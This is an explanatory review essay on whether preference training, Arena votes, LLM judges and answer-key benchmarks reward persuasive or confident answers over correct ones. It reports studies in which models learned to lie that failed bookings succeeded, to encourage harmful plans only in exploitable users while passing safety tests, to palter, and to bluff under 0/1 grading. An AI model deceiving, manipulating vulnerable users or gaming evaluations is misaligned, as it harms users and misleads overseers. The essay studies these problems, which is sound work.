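Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In this example, with β = 2, a penalty of 1.7 would bring agreement back to 50%. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing but have not tested it in training. The method would also require a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a model only hints at it.

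In cases of sycophancy, the user already holds the mistaken belief, so they don't show that a model can talk people into new errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes a little closer to persuasion. It compares a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% from the baseline. All four kinds of language also became more common on the paper's Marketplace benchmark. However, these are measurements of the text, and readers may not believe a vague or unsupported claim.

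In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured changes in people's opinions directly. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of its tendency to refuse requests, and trained it in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, which made the model willing to follow instructions to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. The 835 US participants gave their views on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, before and after reading a short text about each.

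| Text shown to participants | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model after the conspiracy stage | 0.103 |
| Model after the persuasive-argument stage | 0.178 |
| Model after the preference stage | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments in the second stage made a clear difference, adding 0.076, while preference training in the third stage added only 0.007, well within chance variation. Preference training may still affect persuasion, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, which includes gains nearly as large as the second stage's. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the second stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

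More importantly for the dispute over RLHF, the winning argument in each pair was the one that had shifted readers' opinions more, whether or not they approved of it, so this was not ordinary preference training. The ten issues also have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became less accurate.

### Feedback from paid annotators and from users

Chandna and colleagues limit their criticism to training on feedback from paid annotators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became too flattering.

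An annotator is typically paid to compare answers to someone else's prompt, following instructions. A user presses thumbs-up in their own conversation, often because the answer pleased them or seemed to solve their problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about which annotator will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, however, may reveal that the person is lonely, trusting or eager for approval, and training can teach the model to treat that person differently.

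The distinction between annotators and users is not always clear. Some annotators chat with the model themselves, so its input includes clues about them. Arena voters are unpaid and judge answers to their own prompts, as users do, but their votes can train a reward model that never interacts with them.

Williams and colleagues tested training on user feedback, using other language models to play the users and rate conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started from Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the rated conversations. The conversations covered four situations: a user seeking therapy-like support, booking a trip, deciding whether to do something harmful, or asking about politics.

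In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

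Next, the researchers made only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the model treats the two groups differently, the harmful behaviour doesn't lower its ratings from the other 98%, so training doesn't remove it.

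This makes the problem hard to detect. A tester who tried the model with 100 typical users would meet only about two who triggered it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training material, improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

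The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided which users would reward harm. It shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many real users behave this way. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some ratings are unrealistic, especially in the conversations about harmful decisions. For evidence from real people, they cite the study by Wen and colleagues and argue that users should be easier to fool than annotators. Carroll, who worked with Williams on this experiment, later co-wrote the criticism of Wen's study, and that criticism weakens this support.

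For ordinary preference training, the answer depends on whether the rater and the model can both determine what is correct. The corrected experiment suggests that when they can, correct answers earn more reward than answers that merely sound correct, and accuracy rises. When they can't, training can make errors more convincing, as the original evaluators found. Training on user reactions carries a further risk, because a model can learn which users are easiest to mislead and mislead only them. All of these experiments used fairly small models. A stronger model could make fewer errors, but those errors might be more convincing. A direct test would repeat the human evaluation with the corrected training and a current model, and count how many wrong answers people accept.

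## What do votes, automated judges and exam scores reward besides correctness?

Arena voters usually choose the right answer when only one of the two is right, but few votes are between a right answer and a wrong one. Jung and colleagues took 2,773 mathematics problems with a definite answer from Arena's 2025 votes and had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark both replies to each problem. The two models agreed on 2,143 problems, and the study kept only these. In 23% of them, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes, discounts and square roots. Voters may do worse on the excluded problems, because a problem on which two AI models disagree is probably hard for a person to check too.

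In another 67% of the problems both replies were right, yet voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. So in about 38 of every 100 comparisons, one right answer beat another, while only 23 had one right answer and one wrong one. This means voters chose on grounds other than the final answer more often than they could have chosen on correctness. Some of those choices are legitimate, since a clear explanation is better than a muddled one. But voters didn't all want the same thing. About half of the winning replies were concise, and about half added context or explanation.

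### Length, formatting and tone

On Arena as a whole, longer answers win more votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a way to estimate this effect and remove it from the ranking. The method, style control, adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …))

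As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of bold phrases, and each g is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The leaderboard estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone, as if the two answers in every pair had the same length and formatting.

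The differences are relative. For length, z starts as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescales the values to make the weights comparable. If a rescaled value of 1 means one standard deviation, as is usual, the weights translate into Arena points as follows.

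| Feature | Weight | Points gained from one standard deviation more | Win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 51% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 51% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50% |

For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth on the text leaderboard in November 2026. Formatting matters much less than length, and some of its apparent effect is due to length. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

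Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

Tone also affects votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a Gemini model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

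These win rates don't adjust for reply length or model quality, and cheerful replies may be longer or come from better models. In the regression, which adjusts for both, length had a weight of 0.238, no tone had a weight larger than 0.043 in either direction, and emojis made almost no difference. Even so, adding tone and emojis to the controls lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7.

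A reply's tone is hard to separate from its honesty. LMArena's example of a "very negative" reply answers a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply explains that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. It is blunt but correct, and a more agreeable reply could easily have accepted the false premise. If voters mark down corrections because they sound unfriendly, their votes also reward replies that leave mistakes uncorrected.

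Some influences on votes are unrelated to an answer's content. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes that users cast partway through an ordinary chat. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding them to the formula, as it does with length.

### What style control cannot remove

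Style control adjusts only for the features someone has chosen to measure, such as length and formatting. If two answers match on those features, every style difference is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Model B from the earlier calculation makes more convincing errors than the more accurate model A, and if their answers had the same length and formatting, B would keep its whole 14-point lead.

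The formula that adjusts votes for style also misses flattery and selective evidence, because a model can compliment a user or leave out studies that count against its answer without adding headings. If a model does this in nearly every reply, the formula cannot separate the votes this wins from votes for quality, and it counts them towards the model's strength. Researchers could add a measure of flattery to the formula, as LMArena did with tone. Confident falsehoods are harder to correct for, because subtracting the effect of confidence would also penalise a model that is confident because it is right. Researchers would first have to find out which claims are false.

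Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the method removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding. Researchers can't measure how much from existing votes. They would need to show voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer at random, which LMSYS said it hoped to do.

### Citations that do not support the claim

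When models search the web, voters favour answers with more citations, even if the cited pages are irrelevant. *Search Arena* tested this on about 800 conversations. It used a language model to split each answer into claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The paper then added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large an advantage in votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If voters regularly opened the links, supporting citations should have earned more votes than irrelevant ones. In some of the irrelevant cases, the model had invented a connection to the source or slightly misstated what the source said.

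This is a correlation, and an answer with more citations of any kind probably also makes more claims, which voters may value in their own right. After allowing for the number of citations, the researchers found that links to technical sites, community blogs and social media were associated with more votes, and links to Wikipedia with fewer. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news, which would make the voters' preference reasonable.

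Length also mattered less when users wanted a single fact. Its weight was 0.156 for those prompts, against 0.334 overall.

### Do Arena scores measure persuasion?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concluding that leaderboards like Arena measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Their evidence is that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. That practice would inflate scores whatever voters reward, so it is weak evidence about persuasion. The votes can't show whether Arena measures persuasion either, because voters pick the better answer but aren't asked whether they believed it.

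One indirect argument is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 may have scored higher than expected in 2025 because they were unusually good at telling people what they wanted to hear. Earlier models' scores had risen in a straight line, by about 159 points a year. That trend predicted 1,384 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1,455, and 1,375 for R1, which scored 1,418. GPT-5 was also above the trend, with its two versions scoring 1,430 and 1,442 against a predicted 1,406. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 also did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether a model reinforces a user's delusions.

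The higher scores have at least three other possible explanations. The line came from a small number of models and may never have been straight. Models that reason at length before answering became common around then, and they may have been better. Arena had also changed its methods and split its single ranking into several, so the old and new scores may not be comparable. The leading models of mid-2025 were all above the line, including those without the poor results on delusions, so whatever lifted the scores was probably not confined to models that indulge their users. The comparison with Spiral-Bench covers only two models, which is too few to show a pattern.

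Better evidence has since come from Arena itself, which in July 2026 introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. For a random sample of battles, a program extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena has labelled more than two million claims this way. In ordinary chat, 87% were true, and an answer contained about five claims on average, which works out at roughly two false claims in every three answers.

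Models that won more votes were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most top models in the ordinary ranking lose points as factuality gets more weight. Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level, while GPT and Grok models rise or stay level. Vote scores have climbed over time at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual.

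This pattern is consistent with models becoming more persuasive, but models can also earn votes by writing better code or following instructions more closely, and a count of true claims measures neither. The factual score also ignores usefulness, so a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. A weak correlation therefore shows that votes are not a good proxy for factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that persuasion explains the difference.

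A much weaker hint comes from Agent Duel, a separate leaderboard for coding agents. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, by its developer micjm (2026), reports on about 3,000 battles in which a grader called Jev decided which of two agents' closing messages was more condescending. Across 12 models, condescension and rank had a correlation of 0.57 (p = 0.052). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.86. Voters might take condescension for expertise, or better models might be more condescending. There was no such link between rank and how confident the models sounded. When Jev could answer "neither", it did so 95% of the time.

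Surge AI, the harshest critic of the voters, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Ignoring ties, random votes would produce disagreement about half the time, so this would make Arena's votes no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 74% success rate in mathematics, or with the 68% agreement between experts and voters in the Search Arena sample. Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and it sells evaluations by vetted human raters. It also lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the ranking, but LMArena's regression found that they had almost no effect. Its argument about incentives is sounder, since voters are not rewarded for checking answers or penalised for choosing wrong ones.

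Arena's defenders reply that preference is worth measuring for its own sake. LMArena said it was good when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, and the Search Arena paper notes that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. This is a good defence of voting on a cover letter, but a poor defence of voting on a factual question such as the size of a cake pan.

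According to its changelog, Arena also discards surplus copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has dropped users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. These filters catch careless and repetitive voting but can't catch someone who reads both answers in good faith and believes the wrong one.

To its credit, Arena commits in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* to publishing its ranking code and part of its data, and outsiders such as Jung and colleagues have used that data to find faults in the votes. However, visitors see the factual ranking only if they switch it on in the leaderboard's filters, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

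### Automated judges

An automated judge trained on votes inherits the voters' tastes. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which ranks new models before people have voted on them. It replaces human votes with those of a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 15 points apart, AutoEval always picked the one that people preferred.

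If voters favour irrelevant citations, this reward model should learn to score them highly. The correlation of 0.98 measures how closely the model's scores match voters' preferences, not whether the voters were right. A developer could use such a model to test thousands of answers in an afternoon and find what voters reward much faster than by waiting for votes.

Arena's reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than two general-purpose language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, did when they acted as judges. But LLM judges still share several human weaknesses. Landgrebe and Smith cite earlier experiments in which they favoured longer answers and gave credit for citations and formatting whether or not the content was correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct even in mathematics, where they only have to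 recognise a right answer.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately introduced different kinds of flaws into answers, then compared how crowd workers, experts and LLM judges rated them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A rater can notice short length or bad grammar just by reading the answer, but has to know the fact or look it up to catch a factual error.

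Developers often use LLM judges to decide whether a new training method has worked, so the judges' biases can mislead them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' preferences with results on a large collection of tests of specific abilities, and found that the preferences did not correlate with the models' knowledge, safety or ability to follow instructions. A training method could therefore improve a model's ratings from the judge without making the model better informed. The judges in these studies favour length and polish, as people do, but it is less clear that they do so more strongly than people, and newer judges may differ.

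A judge that predicts votes well can still be bad at recognising correct answers, so developers need to test the two abilities separately. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides data for both tests. It contains 16,038 pairs of answers that Arena voters had compared, and 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all already marked correct or incorrect. Giving a judge a way to look things up may help more than choosing a better judge. Arena does this with the search agents in its factual ranking.

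### Exams that reward guessing

Scoring against an answer key removes the influence of voters' taste, but it can reward guessing. Most exam-style benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this teaches models to bluff, because "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.2, and if it admits that it doesn't know, its score is 0. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for guessing becomes

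0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2,

and the model does better to abstain. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above k / (k + 1). With a penalty of 3, that is 75%. With no penalty it is zero, so even a one-in-a-million guess is better than none.

The proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies to any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and never gives credit for abstaining. Even if the model is unsure which answer the grader will accept, some answer must have a chance of being accepted, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

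This kind of grading is common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Companies quote scores from several of these when they release a model.

An ordinary exam can give a model a lower score for becoming more careful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small model that rarely abstained. Training gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterwards it abstained on 27.5% of GPQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, assuming that the original model answered all of them.

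| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Ordinary exam score | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 50.6 | 0 | 49 | −1 |
| After training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 44 | 16 |

The trained model made far fewer mistakes, yet it would score five points lower on an ordinary leaderboard. It also gave fewer correct answers, so a user who can easily check a guess might prefer the original, but the trained model is clearly safer for someone who can't.

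Too much credit for abstaining creates the opposite problem. Under the reward in this experiment, a model could get full marks by never answering. The trained model still answered most GPQA questions, so something else in its training must have kept it from always abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

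Bluffing in an exam differs slightly from persuasion because an answer key rewards the guess itself. If the grader looked only at the final answer, a model could say it was unsure without losing the point. But it would gain nothing by saying so, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that human raters often prefer answers that sound certain. A model trained on both exam scores and human ratings therefore learns to guess and to sound certain.

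Arena's factual ranking shows how a score can reverse the incentive to guess. If one model makes a claim and its opponent makes none, a true claim earns a tie and a false one a loss. Counting a tie as half a win, a model that guesses with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.1 of a win against an opponent that declines to answer, and the opponent would average 0.9. But a model that answers correctly can only tie with one that refuses, so Arena still depends on its voters to reward the useful model.

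## How do labs compete for leaderboard rank, and who pays for the ranking?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement quoted an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place. But that score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When Arena ranked the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd, behind models that were many months older.

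Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers tended to be long and enthusiastic, with plenty of emojis. Style control moved this version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain little of the thirty-place gap. The votes don't show whether the tuning made Maverick better at conversation or gave it an agreeable manner that style control doesn't measure.

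Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its own policies.

### The best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 other versions that Meta had tested on Arena under code names before the release. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 private versions in early 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A company could see all its private scores and publish only one. The study covered two million battles between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and identified the private versions from another 5,800 battles collected from the site.

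Singh and colleagues had a stake in Arena's rankings because eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes there. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

If a lab publishes only its best score, that score will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so chance raises some scores and lowers others, and the highest is usually one that chance raised. The standard error measures the typical size of these errors. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5 / √2,000, or 1.1 percentage points, which is about 8 points on Arena's scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be too high by the amounts below.

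| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18 |

For comparison, 15 points separated first place from third in November 2026.

More votes shrink this excess. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it falls to zero as new votes come in. The calculation above would give 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. If LMArena combines the votes from before and after the release, another 2,000 votes would halve the 16-point excess for 27 versions, and 18,000 would cut it to less than two points.

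Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. The first figure would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second 27 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism of the 100-point claim.

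But new votes remove only the luck. Suppose that a company's 27 versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each test has a standard error of 8 points. The best score will be about 34 points above the average. New votes will remove the 7 or 8 points that came from luck, but the other 26 or so will stay because voters really do prefer that version. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Private testing does that if the winning version is more accurate or more useful, but if voters prefer it because its mistakes are harder to notice, the company has found its most persuasive model instead.

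Cohere tested both kinds of advantage on the live site. It submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over twice its standard error, which makes it harder to attribute to chance.

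Private testing may also explain how quickly the lead changed hands. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly top the ranking twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity to test. Large companies submitted more, it said, because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, at least twice as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

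A rule can be the same for everyone and still favour companies that can afford to build 27 versions. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and asked Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena kept its policy of publishing results only for models that are publicly available. It announced three smaller changes:

- The rules would state that every developer may test several versions before release.
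- If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.
- The site would mark the models it had retired from battles.

The provisional label addresses scores inflated by luck, but it doesn't stop companies from searching for whatever voters like. A company that tests exactly 10 versions also avoids the label, even though its best score would be about 12 points too high at 2,000 votes.

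The third change addressed a complaint about old models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts. If visitors later ask more coding questions, for example, the score of a retired model that was good at coding does not rise.

### Votes and prompts as training data

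A developer that runs its model on its own servers also receives every prompt visitors send to the model on Arena, so extra private versions bring in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their own models' battles.

The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several top models.

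The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, mostly because they counted different things. LMArena criticised a figure of 8.8% and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers release everything needed to rebuild them. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% to models that people can download but not fully rebuild, for a total of about 39%.

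To find out how much Arena data helps, Cohere's researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it coming from Arena. A GPT-4o judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
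|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. On Arena's scale, the change in win rate would equal about 205 points. LMArena rejected this as evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions and an automated judge scored the answers. Rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on Arena, but a model trained on similar prompts could improve more with the automated judge than with voters. The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra wins came from better answers or more appealing ones, because a multiple-choice exam misses many useful skills, such as writing a clear explanation.

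Arena has since shown that training on its votes can move a model up a live ranking. In October 2026 it reported on a training method that combined five million of its votes on images with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The method raised FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, to second place on the human-voted image leaderboard. That result doesn't carry over directly to factual questions, because a picture usually has no correct answer and the explicit criteria may have contributed much of the gain.

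Companies may be able to compare most of their candidate models without live votes. Arena suggests using AutoEval, its automated imitation of the voters, to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them on the site. A company could then submit only one version, so a limit on private tests would no longer restrict how many versions it could compare.

### How easily can a rank change?

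Small differences between scores make ranks fragile. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing three votes in a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the leader. The three votes had to be carefully chosen, and a lead that depends on three votes is a statistical tie. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required changes in rank to exceed the margins of error, they needed to alter about 13 times as many votes on average.

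Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate how far someone could deliberately move a model in the rankings. They tested dishonest votes, unusual choices of prompts, and the addition of extra models. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45, but most models moved much less. The researchers did not try this on the live site.

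These methods work because a model's score depends on its results against every other model, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each model wins.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
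| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first even though most voters prefer A to B. A would rank first if C were removed. Nobody has cheated. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same order if every pair meets equally often. In the real data, Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one family of models could shift another model by up to four places.

This gives companies a reason to enter many similar models, even if they don't choose the best score afterwards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines what a developer can gain by submitting near-copies of its own model.

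One defence is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. The largest gain from adding models then fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter dishonest voting, they suggest that sites verify voters' identities and look for people whose votes consistently help one model. To stop unusual prompts from distorting the ranking, a site could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight.

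Arena's size offers some protection. The number of altered votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, and the largest simulated attacks used about 10% of the votes. On a leaderboard with nine million votes, 10% would be about 900,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, have had vote totals closer to the simulation's.

### Training for the test

Companies can also compete within the rules by training for whatever a leaderboard measures. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this as a game. Each developer has a model with some general ability and can pay to raise its score with training aimed at the benchmark. Its payoff is

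reward for its rank − cost of the extra training.

They show that such games generally have no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own. For example, suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place nothing. Model A is slightly better than model B, but B's developer could overtake it by spending $2 million on training for the test. If neither developer trains for the test, B's developer has a reason to spend the money. A's developer can then regain the lead by spending a little as well. If B's developer stops spending, A's developer can save money by stopping too, but then B can overtake again for $2 million.

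The competition can stabilise if overtaking a rival takes more effort than the higher rank is worth. In this example, neither developer would then train for the test, and the better model would rank first. Chen and colleagues propose to achieve this with tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's organiser gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. The first training steps raise a score most, so once every model has had them, a developer gains little by adding more. In a test with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, after 3,000 steps of training by the organiser, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

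This would be difficult to apply to Arena. The organiser would need permission to train each company's model, presumably on answers that voters liked. That could remove one company's head start in pleasing voters, but it would not address errors that voters overlook. The ranked models would also differ from the ones people can use.

A shared leaderboard may also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how preference-based rankings lead companies to make similar investments. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking by ordinary win rate can encourage similar products, while other ways of weighting wins can encourage specialisation. If voters share a blind spot, companies training for the same votes may all learn to exploit it.

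### Arena's customers

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. According to LMArena's launch post, customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates.

Arena's sales grew quickly, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That figure is recent income scaled up to a full year, so Arena was earning roughly $8 million a month. Its chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, notes that Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively labs test and release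 models.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | no paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

LMArena announced the first two amounts, and Arena announced the third. The first valuation is inferred from a Reuters report that the company's value had tripled by January. The revenue figures for the last two rounds come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors in October. Both firms have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

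Arena therefore takes money from companies whose products it compares. It could be tempted to favour a large customer, as a credit rating agency might go easy on a company that pays for its rating. It also earns more when developers run more tests, so it has a financial reason to resist a strict limit on how many private versions they can test.

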